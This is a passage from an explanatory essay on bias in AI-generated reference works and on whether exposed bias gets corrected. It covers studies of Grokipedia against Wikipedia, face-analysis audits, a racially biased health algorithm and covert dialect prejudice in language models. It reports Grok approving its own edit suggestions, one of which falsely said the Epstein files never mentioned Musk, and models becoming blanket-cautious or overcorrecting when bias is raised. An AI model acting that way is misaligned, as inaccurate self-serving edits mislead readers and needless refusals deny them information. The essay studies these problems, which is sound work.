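The four judges disagreed about how much bias there was. Claude rated only a quarter of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. All four gave the same rating to just 24% of the articles, though their ratings were within one point of each other for 88%. A study with only one judge could have found bias in most of the articles or in few of them, depending on which model it used. The direction of the difference between the sites is therefore much better supported than its size.

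Vlahos and colleagues consider Grok's judgement of its own work especially strong evidence that the bias is in the text and not in the judges. The judgement does make it unlikely that Grok simply favoured its own writing. But Grok found the smallest difference of the four judges, and the judges are not independent. They were trained on much of the same web text, including Wikipedia, so they may all have learned to treat Wikipedia's style as neutral.

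The instructions could have added to this problem, because they defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does. Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles. The models gave the same rating 86% of the time, so the result does not depend on the definition. However, a model that had learned Wikipedia's standard in training would apply it even without the definition.

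No human readers checked the AI ratings. A good check would be to show people from several countries and political parties a sample of passages without naming the site. If they also found Wikipedia more neutral, the AI ratings would be much more convincing.

### American politicians, stretched apart

Voting records offer a standard that does not depend on any reader's impression of an article. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,162 Democrats and Republicans in February 2026 and 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections. They used a classifier, a program that estimates from each sentence whether its author supports conservatives or liberals. The score for a biography is

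lean = average probability that the author supports conservatives − average probability that the author supports liberals

In one example, Wikipedia reports only that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law against abortion. Grok's version opens by calling him a "longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's estimate that the author supports conservatives rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

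In February, 89% of the Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. For Democrats the figure was 53%, and the average change was close to zero. These figures suggest a bias in favour of one party, but the Democratic average does not show how individual biographies changed.

For 1,022 of the politicians, Koch and Posztos had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). On both sites, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seemed. On Grokipedia the increase was about twice as steep, with a slope of 0.437 compared with 0.210. The difference between the sites follows roughly this line:

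change in lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

| Voting score | Change from Wikipedia to Grokipedia |
|---|---|
| −0.6 (very liberal) | 0.07 to the left |
| −0.3 | almost none |
| 0 | 0.07 to the right |
| 0.3 | 0.14 to the right |
| 0.6 (very conservative) | 0.20 to the right |

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia places politicians further apart on the political spectrum than Wikipedia does, but does not favour a party. The wider spread is clear, but their formula also includes a shift to the right. A politician exactly in the middle moves right by 0.067, and only those more liberal than about −0.3 move left. This shift could add a bias or remove one, depending on how far left Wikipedia was to begin with. The study cannot show which, because the classifier's scores are meaningful only for comparing the two sites.

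They suggest that Grok may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. This would fit Vlahos and colleagues' finding that Grokipedia flatters politicians in general. It fits less well with their finding that Grokipedia treats socially liberal politicians less favourably, although their study covered many countries and measured how favourably the text treats the politician, not what the author's politics appear to be.

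Another, less troubling explanation is that Grok may write more about people's positions. That would stretch the spectrum even if every sentence were fair, because the classifier cannot distinguish taking a politician's side from describing what the politician believes. The result was similar for the third of the pairs closest in length, so longer entries are not the main cause. Grokipedia's Republican biographies also contained more phrases typical of Republican speeches in a count that needs no language model. Neither check shows whether Grok was endorsing the positions, and people would have to read the sentences to find out.

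Koch and Posztos also tested whether Grok favoured candidates whom Musk supports. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference could easily be due to chance. The test rules out strong favouritism, but it included too few people to rule out a slight amount.

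The pattern was almost the same in February and November, despite a major rewrite of the site in between. This matters because most other studies examined the first version, which was quite different. Among the politicians Vlahos and colleagues studied, the average entry shrank from about 15,500 words to 6,500 in the next version.

### Getting an entry corrected

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia. A registered user can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. An entry's public log lists each suggestion as in review, approved, rejected or implemented.

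At first, Grok typically decided on a suggestion in about three minutes. But it soon began writing most of the suggestions it judged. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, which found that Grok was submitting more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own, slightly less than the 70% it accepted from people.

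Some of Grok's suggestions contained serious errors. The day after the US government released a batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, although they had mentioned him several times.

In the summer of 2026, Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson noticed that suggested edits to Grokipedia were no longer getting answers. As a test, they suggested adding that SpaceX had sold shares to the public, which had been in the news for weeks. Other users had already suggested this, but the entry still did not mention it. DiResta and Robertson then examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found no decisions after late April and a backlog of 13,002. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped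 Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*).

Spam does not explain the stoppage. Factual updates made up 97% of the suggestions, and before April Grok had approved about three-quarters of them.

The log of past decisions was unreliable too. A rewrite of the site on 14 March removed many of the passages that users had highlighted, and the software then relabelled approved suggestions as rejected. In the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved changes were now listed as rejected, although the entry seemed to include them. An outside researcher who relied on the log would have concluded that Grok had accepted far fewer corrections than it actually had.

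Grokipedia is being updated again after a five-month stoppage that xAI did not announce. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok had begun to recheck some entries and process users' suggestions. Adair confirmed in November that updates had resumed but still called the site "a hot mess". The unannounced stoppage remains a serious fault in a reference work, because readers could not tell that an entry was out of date.

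Wikipedia's process is slower and more quarrelsome than Grokipedia's, but anyone can see it. Each article has a record of every change and a page where editors argue, and a reader who disagrees can edit the text or join the argument. When Jimmy Wales objected to an article, other editors could refuse him in public. On Grokipedia, nobody outside xAI can see or change the instructions Grok follows when it rejects a suggestion.

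Openness probably reduces bias. Koch and Posztos cite earlier research that found less bias in Wikipedia articles with more revisions. But openness works only where enough people take part, and it has not corrected Wikipedia's shortage of biographies of women. Grokipedia's contributors are an even narrower group. DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people submitted 43% of the suggestions that came from humans. Hadad and colleagues found that early contributors concentrated on subjects such as Musk and his companies, Hitler, Putin and climate change.

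### What Grokipedia does well

Bill Adair, a journalism professor who founded PolitiFact, compared the articles about him in Wikipedia and Grokipedia. Wikipedia's has 700 words and no errors, but Adair complains that it dwells on trivial events, neglects more important ones and includes no criticism of his work.

Grokipedia's entry has 5,600 words and 32 errors, or about one every 175 words. Grok seems to have invented only seven of them. The entry also explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. A separate entry gives Adair a career in minor-league baseball, because Grok combined him with a player of the same name who died in 2002.

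Adair would give Grokipedia's prose a D, but he still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from it. Grok is good at finding details on obscure websites, and it adds context that Wikipedia often lacks. He also thinks it can bring balance to articles that need it.

Grok can also sometimes present information better than Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis mention the Canadian actress Ellen David, whose career Wikipedia described in one long sentence listing her films. Grok wrote a readable summary and put the roles in a table.

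These strengths suggest that a model could instead search for sources on a neglected subject and pass them to a human editor, who would catch errors such as confusing two men named Bill Adair. This resembles the role that Wales would allow AI agents on Wikipedia. It could help most with people and places that have short articles, where there is more to add, but an editor would also find it hardest to check the model's findings on those subjects.

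### Other AI systems as readers

Grokipedia's direct readership is modest. It had an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026. (Its own counter showed 83 million views of the entry on Barack Obama since the launch, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless many of them came from automated programs.)

Grokipedia's text also reaches people through chatbots. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis in which the marketing-software company Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. Grokipedia is a minor source for these systems, but it reached this level within five months of its launch.

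The number of citations does not measure how often the answers repeated an error or a slant. The risk of repeating one is probably greatest in data voids, where a chatbot finds few other pages. During the stoppage, a chatbot could also have cited an entry that was months out of date, with no sign that Grok had stopped maintaining it.

Copying can also make a Wikipedia editor's mistake or prejudice appear to have two sources. If Grok takes a claim from Wikipedia, a chatbot that finds it on both Wikipedia and Grokipedia may treat the agreement as confirmation.

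## Whether exposing bias leads to correction

Readers who reported errors in Grokipedia in the summer of 2026 got no answer because Grok had stopped accepting or rejecting suggestions. Optimists promise that faults will be corrected as well as exposed. The evidence for correction varies greatly depending on whether it is left to an individual, a company, a community of experts or volunteers, or a language model.

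### People who judge their own decisions

People find it hard to see prejudice in their own choices because they remember their reasons, and the reasons seem innocent to them. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, tested whether it would help to attribute the choices to an algorithm. In nine experiments, more than 6,000 participants rated Airbnb listings or ride-hailing drivers. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes the first experiment. Each listing had a star rating and a host whose name was distinctively white or distinctively African American, and participants rated how likely they were to rent it. The researchers then explained that a host's race can influence such ratings, and showed each participant one of four things:

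- the participant's own ratings, correctly labelled
- the participant's own ratings, presented as an algorithm's
- the participant's own ratings, presented as another person's
- the ratings of a real algorithm, based on the participant's preferences

Participants thought bias was more likely to have influenced the ratings when they believed an algorithm had made them, even if the ratings were their own. Experiments on age, gender and attractiveness had the same result.

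Participants saw as much bias in other people's ratings as in an algorithm's, so distrust of machines does not fully explain why they saw less in their own. Reluctance to criticize themselves does not fully explain it either. *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, a Boston University article by Morewedge, reports that the difference remained when participants could earn a cash bonus by making the same judgment as someone else who had seen the same ratings. It also remained among participants who were women or Black. When asked about star ratings, which are an acceptable reason to choose a listing, people acknowledged the influence on themselves as readily as on the algorithm.

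In the last experiment, participants could change the ratings. They were more likely to correct ratings they thought an algorithm had made, and those ratings ended up less biased.

However, participants were correcting ratings that they did not think of as their own. The experiment did not measure how they rated the next group of hosts, so it is not evidence of lasting change. A participant could have finished it believing that the algorithm was prejudiced and that they were not. Morewedge writes that people "put the blame on algorithms". He told Advanced Science News, in *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), that the work is at an early stage, and he proposes using it in training against bias.

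Participants also knew which bias to look for, and people who aren't told often miss it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* reports a hiring experiment with 260 people, in which about 60% did not notice that the algorithm advising them was biased. The study cites earlier research showing that people are quicker to object to a bias when it goes against their own views. If so, people who share a prejudice are less likely to notice it in an AI system's output.

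Telling people about their own bias can also fail. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) compared two kinds of advice from an AI system. One kind gave people feedback on the bias in their decisions. Many were unmoved because they were confident in their own fairness, and others rejected the feedback because their idea of fairness differed from the one the system used. The other kind, which worked better, led people to review the criteria they had used and adjust them to meet a measure of fairness. It made them less sure of their decisions, but only 19 of 49 identified specific biases of their own.

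### Face-analysis companies that an audit named

The best evidence on whether companies correct bias once it is exposed comes from tests of programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly light-skinned men, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own from portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the programs was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

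The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, adding Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups on which each program did worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
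|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | no | not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | no | not measured | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. The new versions made fewer mistakes overall, so the companies narrowed the gap without giving up accuracy.

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the difference was due to naming the companies. But IBM and Microsoft both cited the audit when they announced their new versions, and a company has reason to hurry when its competitors are named alongside it.

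IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only answers in which its program was at least 99% confident, which removed many of the hard cases. If outside researchers had not repeated the test, IBM's figure would have been the only evidence of how well the repair had worked.

### The tasks that nobody had audited

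A later audit checked whether the improvement had spread. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, used photographs of 80 celebrities to test Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that earlier audits had left out. By then the follow-up audit had named Amazon as well. These are the gaps in accuracy between the best and worst groups in October 2019, again in percentage points:

| Company | Guessing gender | Guessing age |
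|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 0.5 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 11.2 |

The gender gap had almost disappeared at the two companies whose gender programs had faced a public audit. Amazon's 0.5 is not directly comparable with its earlier 31.4, because celebrity photographs may be easier than portraits of politicians. But Clarifai's 19.1 shows that the new photographs were not easy for every program.

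For age, which no audit had covered, Microsoft's and Amazon's systems did far worse on darker-skinned women than on the group they handled best. Clarifai's gap was smaller, but its system got only 55% of the ages right. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks the audits test. Without an earlier measurement for age, the gap could also have been shrinking slowly for other reasons. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, is consistent with Raji and colleagues' suggestion. It describes an audit of five commercial image-tagging systems that also did worse on people with dark skin, and a study in which programs were better at recognizing household objects from richer homes.

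The repairs had problems of their own. To get more varied training data, IBM collected photographs from Flickr. The uploaders had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to their use in a facial recognition dataset. Raji and colleagues also doubt that guessing gender was the right task to improve, because even an accurate program has no category for people who are neither men nor women. A museum that used one to catalogue old photographs would mislabel fewer Black women, but it would still label everyone as either a man or a woman.

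### Google's missing gorillas

In 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologized and stopped the app from using the label.

Tom Simonite (2018) tested Google Photos with thousands of animal pictures for Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill (2023) repeated the test for The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas*, and the app still could not find a gorilla eight years after the scandal.

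The block was sensible as an emergency measure because a repeat of the insult would do much more harm than a failed photo search. But the company kept it for years, and it prevents outsiders from finding out whether the underlying program has improved. A block can also make a bias look solved, since the app would get a perfect score on a test that counts only racist labels.

Reference systems can make the same choice. A chatbot that refuses every question about an ethnic group will never repeat a stereotype about it, but readers will learn nothing about the group. Google later made the opposite mistake with Gemini's images of historical figures, again applying a simple rule where the program needed to distinguish between cases.

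### A health program that predicted the wrong thing

The health program that Mullainathan contrasted with prejudiced employers is a more encouraging case because Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, could see its input data, its scores and the outcome it was meant to predict. Outside testers rarely have access to all three.

The program did not use patients' race, and it passed one reasonable test of fairness by predicting costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with a middling score, for example, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs with illness and found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

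The researchers then trained new versions of the program that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. The second version was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but the program was meant to find people who needed help.

The study also shows how much people corrected the program in practice. The program only made suggestions, and doctors who could see a patient's records helped decide whom to enrol in the extra care.

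| How patients were chosen | Share who were Black |
|---|---|
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| As doctors and administrators actually chose | 19.2% |
| The sickest among patients with similar scores, as a program predicted | 26.9% |

The actual decisions closed about a tenth of the gap between the first figure and the last, and even that difference could be due to chance. Eligibility rules limited what doctors could do, so the figures do not measure their judgment alone. Still, the result is a warning for encyclopedias and dictionaries that plan to have a person check an AI draft, because the reviewers here were experts who had the relevant facts and mostly left the bias in place.

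The developer could do much more. Its program had missed nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients, but a retrained version that accounted for patients' health reduced the bias by 84%, according to KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals*.

This work began before the publicity. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the study did not name the developer and that the researchers were already working with it when the study came out. New York's regulators named the company within days, telling UnitedHealth Group to show that the program, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it. In a letter quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they called the results "unlawful in New York". Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019)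 reported that the company defended its product. The 84% figure comes from a trial and does not show which version hospitals went on to use or how they used it.

### Medical formulas and Wikipedia's missing women

No single company owns most reference knowledge, so corrections usually depend on a community. In medicine, for example, doctors use published formulas to estimate risks, and some of these treated race as a cause. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a 2007 calculator that estimates whether a woman who has had a caesarean can safely attempt a vaginal birth next time. The calculator put the chance of success 15% to 18% lower for Black and Hispanic women, with no clear biological reason.

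Researchers tested the calculator on women in the United States, Canada and Sweden and found that including race did not meaningfully improve its predictions. A version introduced in 2021 replaced race with clinical facts such as long-term high blood pressure and worked just as well. The correction took 14 years, even though each birth showed whether the prediction had been right, a clearer test than most disputes about cultural bias offer.

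Wikipedia's editors have no such check on who deserves a biography, but volunteers have been writing about missing women for more than a decade. According to Women in Red, women's share of English biographies rose by only about three percentage points in nine years, to a fifth. At that pace, it would reach half in roughly 80 years. Reaching half sooner by adding only biographies of women would require nearly 1.3 million new ones.

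The total also understates how much editors' habits may have changed, because it includes everything they wrote earlier. Suppose an encyclopedia has a million biographies, 17% of them about women, and editors add half a million more, 27% of them about women. The overall share rises only to 20.3%.

It is harder to say how much of the rise the campaign caused. More women now hold the kinds of position that lead to a biography, so the share would probably have grown without it. Article quality gives somewhat better evidence. Aaron Halfaker (2017), in *Interpolating Quality Dynamics in Wikipedia and Demonstrating the Keilana Effect*, used a program to estimate the quality of articles month by month. Articles about women scientists had been worse than Wikipedia's average, but they overtook it after the editor Emily Temple-Wood, known on the site as Keilana, and others began a campaign to improve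 them. Other articles did not improve in the same way over that period, so the campaign is a likely cause.

Isabelle Langrock and Sandra González-Bailón (2022), in *The Gender Divide in Wikipedia*, found that two feminist campaigns succeeded in adding missing content about women but had less success against the structural biases that limit how visible that content is. Tripodi found that many deletion nominations concern women, so volunteers must also spend some of their time defending what they have written.

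AI tools can help with the first step. In 2018 the company Primer built a program called Quicksilver, which learned from 30,000 Wikipedia biographies of scientists what sort of press coverage such people usually have. James Vincent (2018) reported in The Verge's *AI spots 40,000 prominent scientists overlooked by Wikipedia* that the program then searched for people who had written scientific papers and found about 40,000 with similar coverage but no article. A list like this saves volunteers a lot of searching. But it reflects journalists' judgment of who matters, so it will leave out women missing from Wikipedia whom journalists also ignored.

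Writing the articles automatically is less promising. Angela Fan and Claire Gardent (2022), in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, had a system search the web and write a biography from what it found. They tested it on 1,500 biographies of women and found that it did worse on women because there were fewer web sources to work from. English Wikipedia's rules now prohibit such drafts, so volunteers have to write the articles, though a tool can still identify who is missing.

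### Asking a model to correct itself

A language model has no reputation to protect and doesn't remember having innocent reasons for what it wrote, so it might be easier to correct than a person. Some experiments support this. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) added a request to their questions, asking models not to rely on stereotypes. Large models trained with human ratings then gave less stereotyped answers, while the answers of small models hardly changed.

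The models could also overcorrect. In one test, a model decided whether to admit students to a law course, and the researchers changed only the student's race. The largest model at first favoured white students by about 3%. After it received the request and reasoned about how to follow it, it favoured Black students by about 7%. It had no way to measure how much correction was needed.

Asking a model for a second answer can also reduce bias. In *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 questions about two people without enough information to answer them, such as which of the two was bad at mathematics. When they told the model to remove bias from its answer and try again, it relied on stereotypes much less. But the right answer was always that nobody could tell, so a model could do well by becoming cautious whenever someone mentions bias. That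 caution would not help a reader who wanted to know what Moroccans eat for breakfast.

These corrections last for one conversation. The next user gets the original answer, unless the developer adds the request to the model's standing instructions or trains the model on the improved answers. The user also has to suspect a bias before asking the model to remove it.

### Prejudice against a dialect

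Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that post-training, which is supposed to make a lasting correction, had removed the prejudice people could easily see but left a related one behind.

They adapted a method that linguists use to study people's attitudes to accents. Listeners hear the same content in two accents and describe the speakers. In place of recordings, the researchers used short texts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and in standard American English. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For each adjective, the measure is

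association = average of log(probability after the African American English text ÷ probability after the standard text)

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the first text and 1% after the second, the natural logarithm of their ratio is about 0.69, so the model links the word with the dialect. A value of zero would mean the dialect made no difference. Neither text mentions race.

The adjectives came from the same series of Princeton surveys that Garg and colleagues used to check word vectors, so the researchers could compare the models with Americans surveyed from 1933 onwards. They tested five families of models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

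When asked about Black people directly, the newer models favoured words such as "brilliant" and "passionate". When given text in the dialect, they favoured words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid". These hidden stereotypes were more negative than any the surveys had recorded among people, and were closest to those from before the civil rights movement.

The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of those who wrote in the dialect and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English. The dialect was irrelevant, so any consistent difference is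 a fault, although the figures do not predict real verdicts because no court works like this.

Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian and Indian English to check whether the models were reacting to non-standard English in general. Both evoked the stereotypes much less strongly.

They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had learned from human feedback, to see what that training had changed. The later model was clearly more positive about Black people when asked directly, but its prejudice against the dialect had not weakened. Larger models understood the dialect better and were less openly racist, yet their hidden prejudice was stronger. The most likely explanation is that raters had seen and marked down insults about Black people, but few had compared how a model treats two ways of saying the same thing.

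Those models are now obsolete, but later tests have found the same division. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had eight models pair words with social groups. The models linked race with crime and gender with science, although they showed little bias when asked about their views directly. Fuentes and Mueller's work on perceived competence suggests that such hidden differences persisted into 2026.

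*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception. The models associated dialect speakers with negative traits and treated them worse in decisions, as Hofmann and colleagues would have predicted. But open prejudice was the larger problem, since the models showed more bias when told that someone spoke a German dialect than when shown the dialect itself. Developers have probably trained their models much harder against insulting Black Americans than against insulting German dialect speakers, because only the first has caused scandals.

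### Conditions for a correction

Some of the successful corrections relied on a standard that was hard to dispute. Almost everyone agreed that a program should recognize a Black woman as well as a white man, and that a health service should find its sickest patients. But a clear standard is not enough. Few people would defend convicting someone for writing "I be" instead of "I am", yet that prejudice survived. There was no simple test for it that companies expected outsiders to repeat.

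Publicly naming a company seems to matter most when it would otherwise do nothing. The health program's developer cooperated without being named and helped the researchers test the repair, which publicity could not have done. The face-analysis audits needed no cooperation because anyone could pay to use the programs. Google Photos was just as easy to use, but outsiders had nothing to measure once Google had blocked the label.

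The power to change a system also varies. IBM could train a new program in a few months. Wikipedia's volunteers can write any biography they like, but only of people whom someone has already written about. A developer controls its model completely but still can't easily remove the influence of state-controlled media, which persists in newer models.

For cultural knowledge, these conditions favour correcting plain facts. Local people can settle when Ethiopians usually have dinner, testers can ask any chatbot, and the developer can add the answer. They would find it harder to settle whether an article on fatherhood should begin with genes or with *ntoro*. Even with plain facts, developers may correct only what the tests cover. For example, the winning system in the SemEval contest did far better on questions about Ethiopia, which had been public for two years, than on questions about countries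 the organizers had just added.
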